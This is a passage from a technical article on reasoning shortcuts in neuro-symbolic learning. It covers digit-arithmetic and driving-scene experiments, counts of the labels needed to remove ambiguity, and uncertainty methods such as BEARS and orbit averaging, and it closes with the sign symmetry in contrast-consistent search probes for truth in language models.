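| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 38.1 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and concept labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

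With nothing added, the models predicted the sums well (F1 scores of 85.1, 99.3 and 98.1) but read almost no digits correctly. The DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Network models that predicted sums best used only three digits. Of the 35 shortcuts, only the two collapses in the table above do that, and neither reads any digit correctly.

In theory, perfect reconstruction excludes 32 of the 34 collapses, including the two that use only three digits. It still allows the one-to-one shortcut and two collapses, because the decoder receives both digits together and needs distinct codes only for the pairs in the training data. In one of these collapses, the model reads the odd digits correctly but reads both 0 and 8 as 4. The decoder can still distinguish 0 from 8 by their partners, since 0 + 6 becomes 4 + 2, while 8 + 2 becomes 4 + 6 and 8 + 4 becomes 4 + 8. In practice, DeepProbLog still used only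 three digits when Marconato and colleagues added both reconstruction and entropy. Either the models never reconstructed the images well, or the extra variables for handwriting style also encoded which digit an image showed. Reconstruction alone also lowered the F1 for the sums, the main task, to 79.8 in DeepProbLog and 76.3 in Logic Tensor Networks.

Only Logic Tensor Networks with entropy, which scored 53.9, improved greatly from a single label-free term. But their F1 for the sums fell from 98.1 to 81.9, so these models had learned some digits without solving the task. Adding reconstruction to entropy raised the F1 for the sums to 97.9, but the model that scored best on the sums classified the odd digits correctly and the even ones incorrectly. This is possible because the two groups have no digit in common.

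Labels for 4 and 9 should be enough to identify every digit, because every alternative solution misreads at least one of them. But the labels barely helped on their own. The semantic-loss models learned 4 and 9 but not the other digits, probably because their separate answer network ties the concepts less closely to the sums. In Logic Tensor Networks, the concept labels disrupted training unless they had a very small weight. Combining the labels with an entropy term raised the concept F1 to 88.0 in DeepProbLog and 98.6 in Logic Tensor Networks. The entropy term discourages collapse but can't distinguish the intended digits from the one-to-one shortcut, which the labels rule out.

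### Driving scenes

Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on about 16,000 dashcam frames from BDD-OIA, using image features from a pretrained object detector. They ran each version ten times and also trained two comparison models on concept labels.

| Model | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog with entropy | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
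| DeepProbLog with both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Extractor trained only on concept labels | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Concept-based model without fixed rules | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Recognising the 21 concepts is difficult even with labels, so about 60 is a more realistic target than 100. The entropy term closed about two-fifths of the gap to 60. Concept labels closed the rest but lowered the F1 for actions by about three points.

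These failures are mostly collapses. For some actions, DeepProbLog mapped every true concept vector to the same output vector. When models were trained with concept labels, their outputs followed the true concepts much more closely, except for left turns. Annotators had often marked the relevant concepts for left turns as absent when they were present, so the models learned to predict that they were absent. Marconato and colleagues don't describe a clean swap of "pedestrian" and "red light" in these models, although that swap is the standard illustration of a shortcut.

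Collapses may be common partly because models tend toward simple solutions. Bortolotti and colleagues observed that models that learn their rules along with their concepts often learn rules much simpler than the true ones. In one of their tasks, the model must determine whether the sum of two digits is odd. It can do this without error by reading every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, so it has to distinguish only two kinds of image instead of ten. Because these models learned their rules, the observation is only indirect evidence about models with fixed rules.

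### Removing the ambiguity one sum at a time

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tested whether models learn the right digits once the data exclude the shortcuts. They started with MNIST-Half, which contains only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, and added more sums. For each version, they trained every method on 10,000 examples and averaged the results of ten runs.

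Both shortcuts of the original task misread every digit except 0 and 1, which make up 41.2% of the test images. A model that solves the task exactly should therefore read either about 41% or nearly 100% of the digits correctly. Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 to the task forces the model to read 2 correctly, and the original sums then determine 3 and 4, so only the intended solution remains. The table gives the percentage of digits that each method read correctly. NeurASP combines a neural network with a logic solver, and the matrix method is Takemura and Inoue's.

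| Method | Original sums | 0 + 2 added | 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP | 41.0 | 41.1 | 99.5 |
| Matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

On the original sums, the two best methods scored almost exactly what a shortcut would give. Every exact solution reads the 0s and 1s correctly, so the three lower scores came from models that hadn't solved the task, even with a shortcut. The 19.1% score matches the share of 0s in the test images, as would happen if the models recognised only that digit.

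After the first addition, NeurASP stayed at 41.1% even though no shortcut remained. A second version, whose rules listed every allowed digit pair, rose to 97.4%. So training can fail to find a task's concepts even when the task determines them uniquely, because identifiability is a property of the best solutions and these models got stuck at worse ones.

Takemura and Inoue also trained models on addition modulo k, for k from 2 to 10, with up to 25,600 examples. Every method had trouble reading the digits when k was between 2 and 5. The number of exact solutions, which more examples don't reduce, helps explain this. A shared extractor can confuse any digits that leave the same remainder when divided by k, so there are four solutions for k = 9, 1,024 for k = 5, and almost 20 million for k = 2.

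Another of their experiments shows how a model can satisfy a logical constraint without learning the concept behind it. The models received labels for every digit except 6. For 6, they had only unlabelled images and the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, the original is a 6. A model can satisfy this rule by never reading an upside-down 6 as a 9. DeepProbLog, NeurASP and the semantic-loss model read at least 93% of the upside-down 6s as something other than 9. They also read every upright 6 as some other digit, which is again a collapse. The matrix method recognised 92.3% of the 6s, and DeepStochLog, a relative of DeepProbLog, recognised 97.7%.

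### Errors that multiplication by zero hides

The main qualification to these results comes from experiments that Xu published in August 2026. Xu trained ten models on the sum of two digits and ten on the product, using a shared extractor and 6,000 random pairs with no deliberate gaps. Every model answered more than 99.8% of the training examples correctly. Xu tested each model on 2,000 new pairs, 20 for each of the 100 digit combinations, and separately counted the cases where a model misread a digit but still gave the right answer.

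| Result | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Both digits correct | 19,353 | 19,398 |
| Digits wrong, answer correct | 0 | 94 |
| Answer wrong | 647 | 508 |

The models read about 97% of the pairs correctly, so they had learned the intended digits. The theory predicts this, because neither task has a shortcut for a shared extractor. By contrast, almost all of the unrestricted addition models of 2023 learned shortcuts.

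All 94 misreadings that left the answer correct occurred when the product was 0. Usually, the model read the 0 correctly and misread the other digit. In 66 cases, it mistook one nonzero digit for another, for example reading 0 and 1 as 0 and 3. In 26 cases, it read the nonzero digit as 0. In the last two, both digits were 0 and the model misread one.

The formula for the answer explains why training doesn't correct these errors. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model assigns to 0 for the two images, then

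P(product is 0) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Once p₁ is 1, this probability is 1 for any p₂. The training example then contains no information about the second digit.

Xu had identified twelve other answers where symmetries don't account for all the alternatives: the even sums from 2 to 16 and the products 4, 9, 16 and 36. Each can come from two equal digits or two different ones. The sum 2, for example, is 1 + 1 or 0 + 2, and no relabelling that treats both positions alike turns (1, 1) into (0, 2). In 12,000 tests on these answers, no model misread the digits and still answered correctly.

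That absence is less surprising than it sounds, because a single misread digit always changes a sum, and it changes any product that isn't 0. In these cases, a model that misreads one digit can get the right answer only if it also misreads the other and the two errors cancel. In the addition task, the models misread about 1.6% of the digits. If these errors were independent, both digits would be wrong in only about five of the 20,000 tests, and most of those would still give the wrong sum.

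Xu made a similar comparison by simulating independent errors at each model's own error rates. In the simulation, 99.9% of the misreadings that preserved the answer occurred where the product was 0, so arithmetic alone explains their location. But the real models averaged 9.4 such errors, compared with 6.2 in the simulation, and all ten made more than in their simulations. The comparison doesn't show what caused the excess.

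Further tests supported the explanation based on zero. When Xu relabelled the digits in the multiplication rule so that 7 played the role of 0, all 33 misreadings of this kind moved to the new answer level. With a separate network for each position, there were 101 such misreadings, all at product 0. The only exception in the addition task was one model that read a 2 and a 7 as 7 and 2. Concept labels for a quarter of the training pairs with product 0 didn't reduce the number of errors.

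### What these errors show about the orbit-size bound

Xu's 94 cases are errors on individual inputs, whereas the symmetry argument describes relabellings of a whole model. For example, a model that misreads one untidy 3 as an 8 still gets the product right if the other factor is 0. If it read every 3 as an 8, it would answer 40 for 3 × 5, and training would correct it.

A model can systematically misread a digit that is only ever multiplied by zero. In their NeurIPS paper, Marconato and colleagues trained models on only three products: 0 × 1, 0 × 2 and 1 × 3. The 2 appears only with a 0, so the labels contain no information about it. The semantic-loss and Logic Tensor Network models never read the 2 correctly, although their answers were almost perfect. Training on the products and sums of these pairs together removed the problem. In Xu's data, each digit usually appears with a nonzero partner,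 which is enough for the model to learn to recognize the digit.

Xu's arithmetic experiments don't test the bound of 1/m on the chance of reaching the intended grounding. Complete addition and multiplication have no symmetry that these extractors can learn, so m is 1 and the bound allows every run to succeed. The results neither support nor weaken the prediction for tasks such as two-bit XOR, where m is 2. They do show that one answer can have many alternative readings without leading to shortcuts, because the other answers can still determine the concepts.

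Xu's last experiment used a rule that does have symmetries, the CLE4EVR rule that two objects must match in colour, shape and material. It has 24 symmetries, so at most one run in 24 starting from random weights should learn the intended names. Xu replaced the images with noisy synthetic vectors, trained 20 models on yes-or-no answers and tested them on matching pairs. In 20,223 of 30,000 tests, the models named at least one attribute incorrectly but still reported a match.

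The 24 relabellings can explain all of these errors, but they would explain any error that still results in a match, because they can turn any of the 12 matching combinations into any other. The high error rate fits the bound, but Xu deliberately added enough noise to make individual misreadings frequent, and the totals combine those with any relabelling of a whole model. Separating the two would require checking in each run which colour, shape or material each output had come to represent.

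## Resolving the ambiguity with outside information, or reporting it

To find out what a model's outputs represent, someone needs at least one input whose concepts they already know. Sometimes one is enough, as in XOR with a shared extractor, where a single image that a person has identified as a 0 shows whether the model has flipped the bits. But real models also occasionally misread an untidy digit. If a model misreads 3% of images, a check with one labelled image is wrong 3% of the time, and a majority vote of three labelled images is wrong about 0.3% of the time.

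Other systems need far more labels, and sometimes none are available. In that case, a model can still avoid false confidence by spreading probability across all the interpretations that fit the data.

### Counting label queries

Takemura and colleagues treat disambiguation as a series of questions. The learner has a list of every mapping from network outputs to concepts that satisfies the constraints. At each step, it picks an output and requests the concept that output should stand for.

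Suppose there are k shortcuts and r possible concept values. With the intended mapping, that makes k + 1 candidates. Each reply is one of r values, so t replies can distinguish at most rᵗ candidates. A strategy that works whichever candidate is correct therefore needs at least

log_r(k + 1)

questions, rounded up to a whole number. It never needs more than one question per ambiguous output, meaning an output on which at least two candidates disagree.

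The four-output example, in which the outer pair and the middle pair must each add up to 3, has eight candidates. Since log₄ 8 = 1.5, the learner needs at least two questions. Suppose it asks about the first output and the reply is 0. The last output must then be 3, which leaves only (0, 1, 2, 3) and (0, 2, 1, 3). If it then asks about the second output and the reply is 1, only the intended mapping remains. Asking about the last output instead would not have narrowed the candidates, because the constraint had already fixed it. Takemura and colleagues therefore suggest asking about the output that takes the largest number of distinct values across the remaining candidates.

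In the modulo-3 example, one label resolves all three ambiguous outputs. The constraints leave three candidate mappings, which are rotations of one another and differ in every position, so the correct value of any output identifies the whole mapping.

The bound also fits MNIST-EvenOdd. The task has 36 exact solutions for a shared extractor, and log₁₀ 36 is about 1.6, so at least two labels are needed. The labels for 4 and 9 discussed earlier show that two are enough in theory, although training with them alone mostly failed.

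Takemura and colleagues also tested a repair procedure that finds a shortcut, adds a label that excludes it, and repeats until no shortcuts remain. It needed one label for two-bit XOR, two for MNIST-EvenOdd, and 21 for the driving dataset BDD-OIA, one for every concept. The BDD-OIA constraints came from a few artificial examples, so using the full training data might lower that number.

### When one label says little about the next input

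All these counts assume that a label for a network output applies to every image that activates that output. This assumption can fail for an unrestricted network, which takes the whole input at once.

In their March 2023 note, Marconato and colleagues count the solutions that remain when annotators label some of the concept vectors in full. As before, S_y is the set of concept vectors with answer y. Let ν_y be the number of those vectors that have labels. The number of deterministic solutions is

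∏ |S_y|^(|S_y| − ν_y) with task labels and concept labels, and

∏ (|S_y| − ν_y)! with perfect reconstruction as well.

A labelled vector has only one permitted reading. Without reconstruction, each unlabelled vector still has all |S_y| permitted readings; adding reconstruction leaves only the readings that permute the unlabelled vectors among themselves.

In three-bit parity, four vectors have answer 0 and four have answer 1. The table shows what happens when annotators label the same number of each.

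| Labelled vectors, out of 8 | Solutions without reconstruction | Solutions with perfect reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 576 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 36 |
| 4 | 256 | 4 |
| 6 | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

With reconstruction, the product equals 1 only if both factors do, and (4 − ν)! equals 1 only when ν is at least 3. Annotators must therefore label three of the four vectors for each answer, six of the eight in total, which determines the position of the last vector in each group. Without reconstruction, annotators must label all eight.

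Marconato and colleagues point out that the number of labels grows linearly with the number of concept combinations, which doubles with every additional bit. The next table compares the three architectures on n-bit parity, using the symmetries found earlier.

| Network | Labels for n = 3 | Labels for n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared extractor | none | 1 bit |
| Separate extractors | 2 bits | 9 bits |
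| Unrestricted, with perfect reconstruction | 6 whole vectors | 1,022 of 1,024 whole vectors |

The rule is the same in each column, but a label fixes more in some columns than in others. With a shared extractor, labelling one 0 fixes the meaning of 0 in every position and combination. With separate extractors, it fixes the meaning of 0 only in that position. An unrestricted network can still exchange (0, 0, 0) with (1, 0, 1) after (0, 1, 1) is labelled.

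An unrestricted network may do better than the count suggests. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so it may extend the labelled readings to other vectors, although the loss does not reward this.

### A second task

Task labels from another set of rules can replace concept labels. In their NeurIPS paper, Marconato and colleagues prove that training on several tasks with the same concepts is equivalent to training on one task that combines all their rules. A remapping therefore remains possible only if it preserves the answers to every task.

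Engineers could use the ambulance's rules as a second task for the driving model. If they also train it on the correct actions for an ambulance in an emergency, swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" causes errors that training can correct, even though nobody has labelled a pedestrian.

The second task must break the symmetry that the first one leaves. If the first task is XOR, asking whether the two bits are equal doesn't help, because flipping both bits preserves both answers. A task that asks for their sum does exclude the flip, since flipping both bits can change the sum.

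Marconato and colleagues tested the idea on the three digit pairs from their multiplication experiment: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The sums alone allow exactly one shortcut for a shared extractor, which reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4:

1 + 0 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2, 0 + 4 = 4.

The products alone leave the 2 undetermined, as described earlier, and they also allow the model to exchange 1 and 3. Only the intended reading fits both the sums and the products. The shortcut for sums gives 0 × 4 = 0 where the product should be 3, and exchanging 1 and 3 gives 0 + 3 = 3 where the sum should be 1.

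The table gives the average F1 score for the concepts over ten runs, out of 100.

| Training task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Products | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Sums and products | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

The shortcut predicts a score of zero on the sums because it misreads all four digits. The semantic-loss models had almost perfect sums, so they probably learned this shortcut. The other two methods scored only about 68 on the sums, so they hadn't fully solved the task. The shortcut is a collapse, not a symmetry, because it merges 0 and 2. The experiment therefore doesn't show a second task removing a symmetric swap, but the theorem covers both cases.

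The obstacle in practice is finding a suitable second task. It needs the same concepts, different rules and its own labelled answers.

### Added rules and labelled prototypes

An added rule, such as the one forbidding a red and a green light at once, acts like a second task whose answer is always "allowed". Marconato and colleagues warn that experts may not be available to write more rules, and that any rule excluding some of the shortcuts would also exclude the intended concepts.

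*Right for the Right Reasons* proposes a way to make better use of very few concept labels. A network maps each image to a point, and the prototype of a concept is the average position of its labelled examples. The model classifies every other image by its squared distance to the prototypes. If the only prototypes are for 4 and 9, and an image's squared distances to them are 1 and 3, the model gives it a probability of e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻³), or about 0.88, of being a 4.

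In an ordinary network, a handful of labelled images contributes only a few terms to the loss, while thousands of unlabelled images push the network towards any reading that satisfies the rules. With prototypes, the labelled images help classify every unlabelled one. To swap 4 and 9, the network would have to place the labelled 4 among the 9s and the labelled 9 among the 4s. The paper's count of the remaining shortcuts assumes that this doesn't happen and that all images of a concept lie nearest to the same prototype.

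With one labelled example per concept, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic, a task about coloured shapes. For MNIST-EvenOdd, that means ten labelled digits, which is still very few, though two suffice in theory. The method seems to help mainly by getting training to reach the right solution, which it didn't do in earlier experiments even though the labels identified that solution.

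### What a model can do without this information

If no labels, second task or distinguishing rule is available, the model can't identify the correct reading, but it can avoid assigning full confidence to either one. Suppose the driving model gives equal weight to the intended reading and the one that swaps "pedestrian" and "red light". When it drives a car, it still makes every decision with certainty because both readings lead to the same action, but when it drives the ambulance, they lead to different actions.

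| On the road | Probability of "stop", car | Probability of "stop", ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Red light only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pedestrian only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

An engineer could program the ambulance to stop unless it is nearly certain that it may go. It would then stop for every pedestrian, unlike a model that had learned the swap undetected. But it would also wait at every red light, so the emergency rule would have no benefit until someone resolved the ambiguity.

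Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) developed a training method for this purpose in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*. It trains several concept extractors one after another and averages their concept probabilities. If one extractor classifies both hazards as red lights and another classifies both as pedestrians, the average has high uncertainty for those two concepts but low uncertainty for green lights, on which the extractors agree. The answers stay correct, as with any mixture of shortcuts.

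Training the same network several times may produce the same shortcut each time, so BEARS rewards disagreement. Let p_t be the concept distribution of the t-th extractor and p̄_t the average over the first t extractors. The t-th extractor maximises

log p_t(y | x) + γ₁ KL(p_t ‖ p̄_t) + γ₂ H(p_t).

The first term rewards the correct answer. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new extractor's concepts differ from the average. The third, the entropy of its concepts, rewards uncertainty within a single extractor. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the weights. Ensembles of five to ten extractors were enough in the experiments, though training time grows in proportion to the number of extractors.

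The usual measure of success is the expected calibration error. It groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model that is always 95% confident and right 40% of the time has an error of 55.

On MNIST-Half, BEARS lowered DeepProbLog's calibration error for concepts from 69 to 37. An ordinary ensemble, without the term that rewards different concepts, lowered it only to 64. On BDD-OIA, BEARS lowered the error for all concepts jointly from 84 to 58. Despite these large improvements, the models are still far too confident. In theory, covering every solution could require a separate extractor for each, which is too many to train for a task like BDD-OIA.

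### Why independent predictions can't express the doubt

Most neuro-symbolic systems predict each concept independently, so they can't represent an even mixture of the two XOR readings. For answer 0, that mixture puts half the probability on (0, 0) and half on (1, 1), with none on the other two pairs. These systems can't represent uneven mixtures either.

Let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second bits are 1. If the answer is certainly 0, the two unequal pairs must have probability zero:

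(1 − a)b = 0 and a(1 − b) = 0.

The first equation requires a = 1 or b = 0. If a = 1, the second equation gives b = 1, and all the probability is on (1, 1). If b = 0, it gives a = 0, and all the probability is on (0, 0). So the model can't assign nonzero probability to both readings without also making the answer uncertain.

Van Krieken and colleagues prove a general version. An independent model can spread probability over a set of concept vectors and still be certain of the answer only if the set consists of every combination of some free bits, with the other bits fixed. This condition can hold when the answer ignores a concept, so in BDD-OIA an independent model could represent uncertainty about `follow`, whose value never affects the action. It can't represent uncertainty between "pedestrian only" and "red light only", because those vectors differ in two bits and the other two combinations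 of those bits would also have to be possible.

They also trained a shared, independent extractor on XOR 20 times. All 20 runs learned to answer correctly, but 11 learned the flipped bits. This directly tests the earlier prediction that at most half of such runs should find the intended grounding, and nine out of 20 is close to that limit. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* reports that 11 of 20 runs also learned the wrong convention on a similar task, in which the bits are the parities of handwritten digits. Across both experiments, 18 of 40 runs learned the right one.

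### Joint distributions over concepts

A network that predicts whole concept vectors can represent the even mixture. Van Krieken and colleagues tried two such networks, a joint one with one output for each pair of bit values and an autoregressive one that predicts the first bit and then the second given the first.

They also tried a different loss, which trains the model to assign equal probability to every concept vector that gives the correct answer. The table compares the results on XOR and on a task without shortcuts, where the answer is 0 if both digits are 1, and 1 otherwise. All figures are percentages except the calibration error, which is on a scale from 0 to 100.

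| Model and loss | XOR: correct answers | XOR: calibration error for concepts | Task without shortcuts: correct concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, usual loss | 99.8 | 55.0 | 99.9 |
| Independent, uniform target | 51.5 | 28.7 | 46.3 |
| Joint, usual loss | 99.7 | 45.0 | 69.3 |
| Joint, uniform target | 99.7 | 6.6 | 75.7 |
| Autoregressive, usual loss | 99.9 | 55.0 | 99.9 |
| Autoregressive, uniform target | 99.9 | 10.2 | 88.8 |

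The joint and autoregressive networks can represent doubt, but with the usual loss they still tended to settle on one reading, since doing so already gives the best possible loss. The uniform target brought their calibration error down to 10 or less. An independent model can't match that target, and it stopped learning XOR.

The last column shows a disadvantage of giving the network more freedom. In the task without shortcuts, the answer 0 identifies the 1s, and an extractor that reads each image separately can then recognise the 0s in mixed pairs. The joint network has unrelated outputs for (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), so nothing it learns about a digit in one pair has to carry over to another pair. The same difference in architecture explains why one network needed fewer labels than another.

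The uniform target is also a problem because it assigns equal belief to all three vectors with answer 1, although for a shared extractor the other examples determine which one is correct. Under this loss, the autoregressive network's share of correct concepts fell from 99.9% to 88.8%, and its calibration error on this task rose from 0.1 to 15.0. Many vectors can share an answer without being confusable, so a target that includes every vector with the right answer can be too broad.

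### Averaging over the orbit

The homotopy-type-theoretic paper proposes the orbit as the target. If the data and the objective give no reason to prefer one member of the orbit over another, a relabelling that leaves the data and the objective unchanged should also leave the model's belief unchanged. Only the uniform distribution over the orbit has this property.

A single trained model is enough to compute it. Let G be the set of symmetries and |G| their number. The averaged model is

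p̄(c | x) = (1/|G|) Σ (σ∘f)(c | x), summed over all σ in G.

Averaging leaves the probability of every answer unchanged, because all the relabelled copies give that answer the same probability. In the earlier XOR example, the average of f and its flipped copy gives the pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) probabilities of 0.10, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.10, and the answer 1 still has probability 0.80. Averaging requires no retraining, and f can be an independent model, because the average of two independent distributions is generally not independent.

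The main experiment uses single digits from 0 to 5. The label distinguishes only three groups: {0}, {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. The digit 0 is therefore identifiable, while the others can be permuted within their groups in 2! × 3! = 12 ways. All the methods below predicted the group correctly at least 99% of the time.

| Method | Models trained | Training epochs | Calibration error on the ambiguous digits |
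|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 1 | 4 | 58.8 |
| BEARS | 5 | 20 | 10.2 |
| Uniform target | 1 | 4 | 5.4 |
| Diffusion model | 1 | 40 | 2.1 |
| Orbit average | 1 | 4 | 1.3 |

The diffusion model is another joint design, which fills in the concepts a few at a time. On the digit-parity task, orbit averaging reduced the calibration error from 53.9 to 1.3. When ten independently trained models were averaged instead, the error depended on chance. One group of ten had an error of 0.5 because its members split evenly between the two conventions, while another had an error of 58.9.

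The orbit average has low error partly by construction. A model that assigns one third to each of three digits and breaks ties at random is right one third of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy whatever it has learned. The method also receives the correct symmetries in advance, whereas BEARS and the diffusion model must find the alternatives through training.

For the same reason, a low calibration error is weak evidence on its own. On the parity task, an independent model trained with the uniform target had an error of only 1.6, but its answers were no better than chance. It had learned nothing and was completely uncertain. Orbit averaging had almost the same error but got 97% of answers correct.

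Calibration doesn't reveal a wrong set of symmetries either. When the experimenters treated 0 as interchangeable with 1 and 2, the calibration error on the ambiguous digits was 0.9, lower than with the correct symmetries. The mistake was still detectable because the share of correct labels fell to 83.5%. Leaving out a real symmetry is harder to notice. When the experimenters included only the exchange of 1 and 2, the labels stayed as accurate as before, but the model remained overconfident about 3, 4 and 5, an error that can't be detected without concept labels.

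Averaging also makes a model worse if a concept label or a pretrained network already determines the correct reading, because it mixes in the swapped one. The average should therefore include only the symmetries that the whole training setup leaves unresolved. And averaging can't reveal shortcuts that no symmetry produces. MNIST-Half has two such shortcuts, but no one-to-one relabelling of its digits preserves the sums, so orbit averaging over digits would leave a confident shortcut unchanged. An ensemble such as BEARS can still detect disagreement among its members.

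### Using the doubt to choose labels

A model's uncertainty estimates can also help annotators choose which objects to label. In the BEARS paper, Marconato and colleagues tested this on the Kandinsky benchmark. They first trained DeepProbLog with ten labelled red squares, then repeatedly requested concept labels for the object the model was least certain about.

Concept accuracy exceeded 90% after 50 requests when objects were chosen using BEARS, but levelled off at about 75% when they were chosen using DeepProbLog's own confidence, no better than choosing at random. DeepProbLog assigned high confidence to concepts it had learned wrongly, so its uncertainty didn't direct the annotators to them.

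## The same symmetry in label-free searches for truth in language models

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), one of the best-known label-free methods for language models, doesn't use the task labels that neuro-symbolic systems train on. It looks inside a language model for a representation of truth, guided mainly by the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. This rule is an XOR, and it stays the same when "true" and "false" are swapped.

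*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS because a language model's output is an unreliable guide to the truth. A model trained to imitate people learns to repeat their misconceptions, and a model trained on people's ratings can learn to make errors that the raters miss. But the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a text, may still represent whether a statement is true. CCS is designed to read the answer from those activations.

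### How the search works

CCS starts with a set of yes-or-no questions and answers each one both ways. For "Are cats mammals?", this gives a contrast pair in which x⁺ is the question followed by "Yes" and x⁻ is the question followed by "No". The researchers record the language model's activations at the end of each text.

The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the effect of the last word, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Call the results z⁺ and z⁻. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, then turns each one into a probability of being true:

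p(x) = σ(θ · z(x) + b).

Here θ is a direction in the space of activations, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only θ and b and leaves the language model as it was. Writing p⁺ and p⁻ for the two probabilities in a pair, the loss for one question is the sum of two terms:

consistency loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence loss pushes at least one of them towards 0. After training, the probe's score for "yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and the answer is "yes" if the score is above 0.5.

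Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, but left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the datasets. On the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2% after a correction for their bias towards certain answers, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, a prefix of absurdly wrong answers lowered the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. Burns and colleagues caution that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual text itself may have confused the model.

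### Exchanging true and false

Suppose a probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "Are cats mammals? No" a probability of 0.2. The table compares this probe with one that swaps these probabilities.

| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Score for "yes" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Exchanged | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | No |

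The first loss depends only on the sum of the two probabilities and the second only on the smaller one, so swapping the probabilities changes neither loss. The swap turns a score of s into 1 − s, which reverses the answer. The symmetry is exact and holds for any pair of probabilities, even when the probe is not confident or consistent.

Each question also has its own term in the total loss, so a probe can swap the probabilities for some questions and not others without changing the total. With n questions, there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which ones to swap, each giving a different set of answers. Ten questions therefore give 1,024 sets of answers with the same loss. One of these sets is entirely right and another is entirely wrong, and the average accuracy across all 1,024 is 50%.

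A shared extractor in the XOR task must flip the values it assigns to all images or to none, but an unrestricted probe can flip its answer to each question separately. The orbit of the correct answers therefore contains every possible set of answers, so the loss carries no information about which answers are right.

### What a linear probe rules out

The probe in CCS is linear, which makes it less flexible. It answers "yes" exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻, and this happens when

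θ · (z⁺ − z⁻) > 0.

Each question therefore contributes one difference vector, z⁺ − z⁻, and the probe can only divide these vectors with a flat boundary through the origin. If each activation consisted of two numbers, the boundary would be a line, which could divide ten vectors in at most 20 ways, so the probe could not produce most of the 1,024 sets of answers.

Real activations usually consist of thousands of numbers. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, point out that a dataset can easily have fewer samples than that. Requiring the probe to be linear then excludes very few sets of answers to the training questions. Subtracting the averages makes the difference vectors add up to zero, so they can't all lie on the same side of the boundary, which rules out answering "yes" to everything or "no" to everything. If the activations have no other linear dependencies,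 a linear probe can produce any of the remaining 1,022 sets of answers with a loss arbitrarily close to zero.

Linearity matters more on new questions, because there is no reason to expect a direction fitted to arbitrary answers to work on them. In the original experiments, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on Amazon product reviews and tested it on other datasets. Its accuracy averaged 71.8%, slightly higher than when it was trained on each dataset separately, so training had found directions with some general meaning. The loss alone can't explain why, since the arbitrary directions score just as well on it.

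Replacing θ and b with −θ and −b reverses all of a linear probe's answers, because it turns every probability p into 1 − p. If p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1, this swaps them and leaves the confidence loss unchanged. Otherwise, the confidence loss can change slightly. In the example above, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01.

The difference arises because the formula rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) corrects this by taking the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ before squaring. With this version, the reversed probe has exactly the same loss as the original. The uncorrected formula breaks some ties, but only by favouring low probabilities, a preference unrelated to truth.

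### Choosing between the two directions

Because of this reversal, a trained CCS probe sorts statements into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues computed the test accuracy both ways and reported the higher figure. That takes one bit of information from the labels, as much as a single labelled digit supplies in the XOR task.

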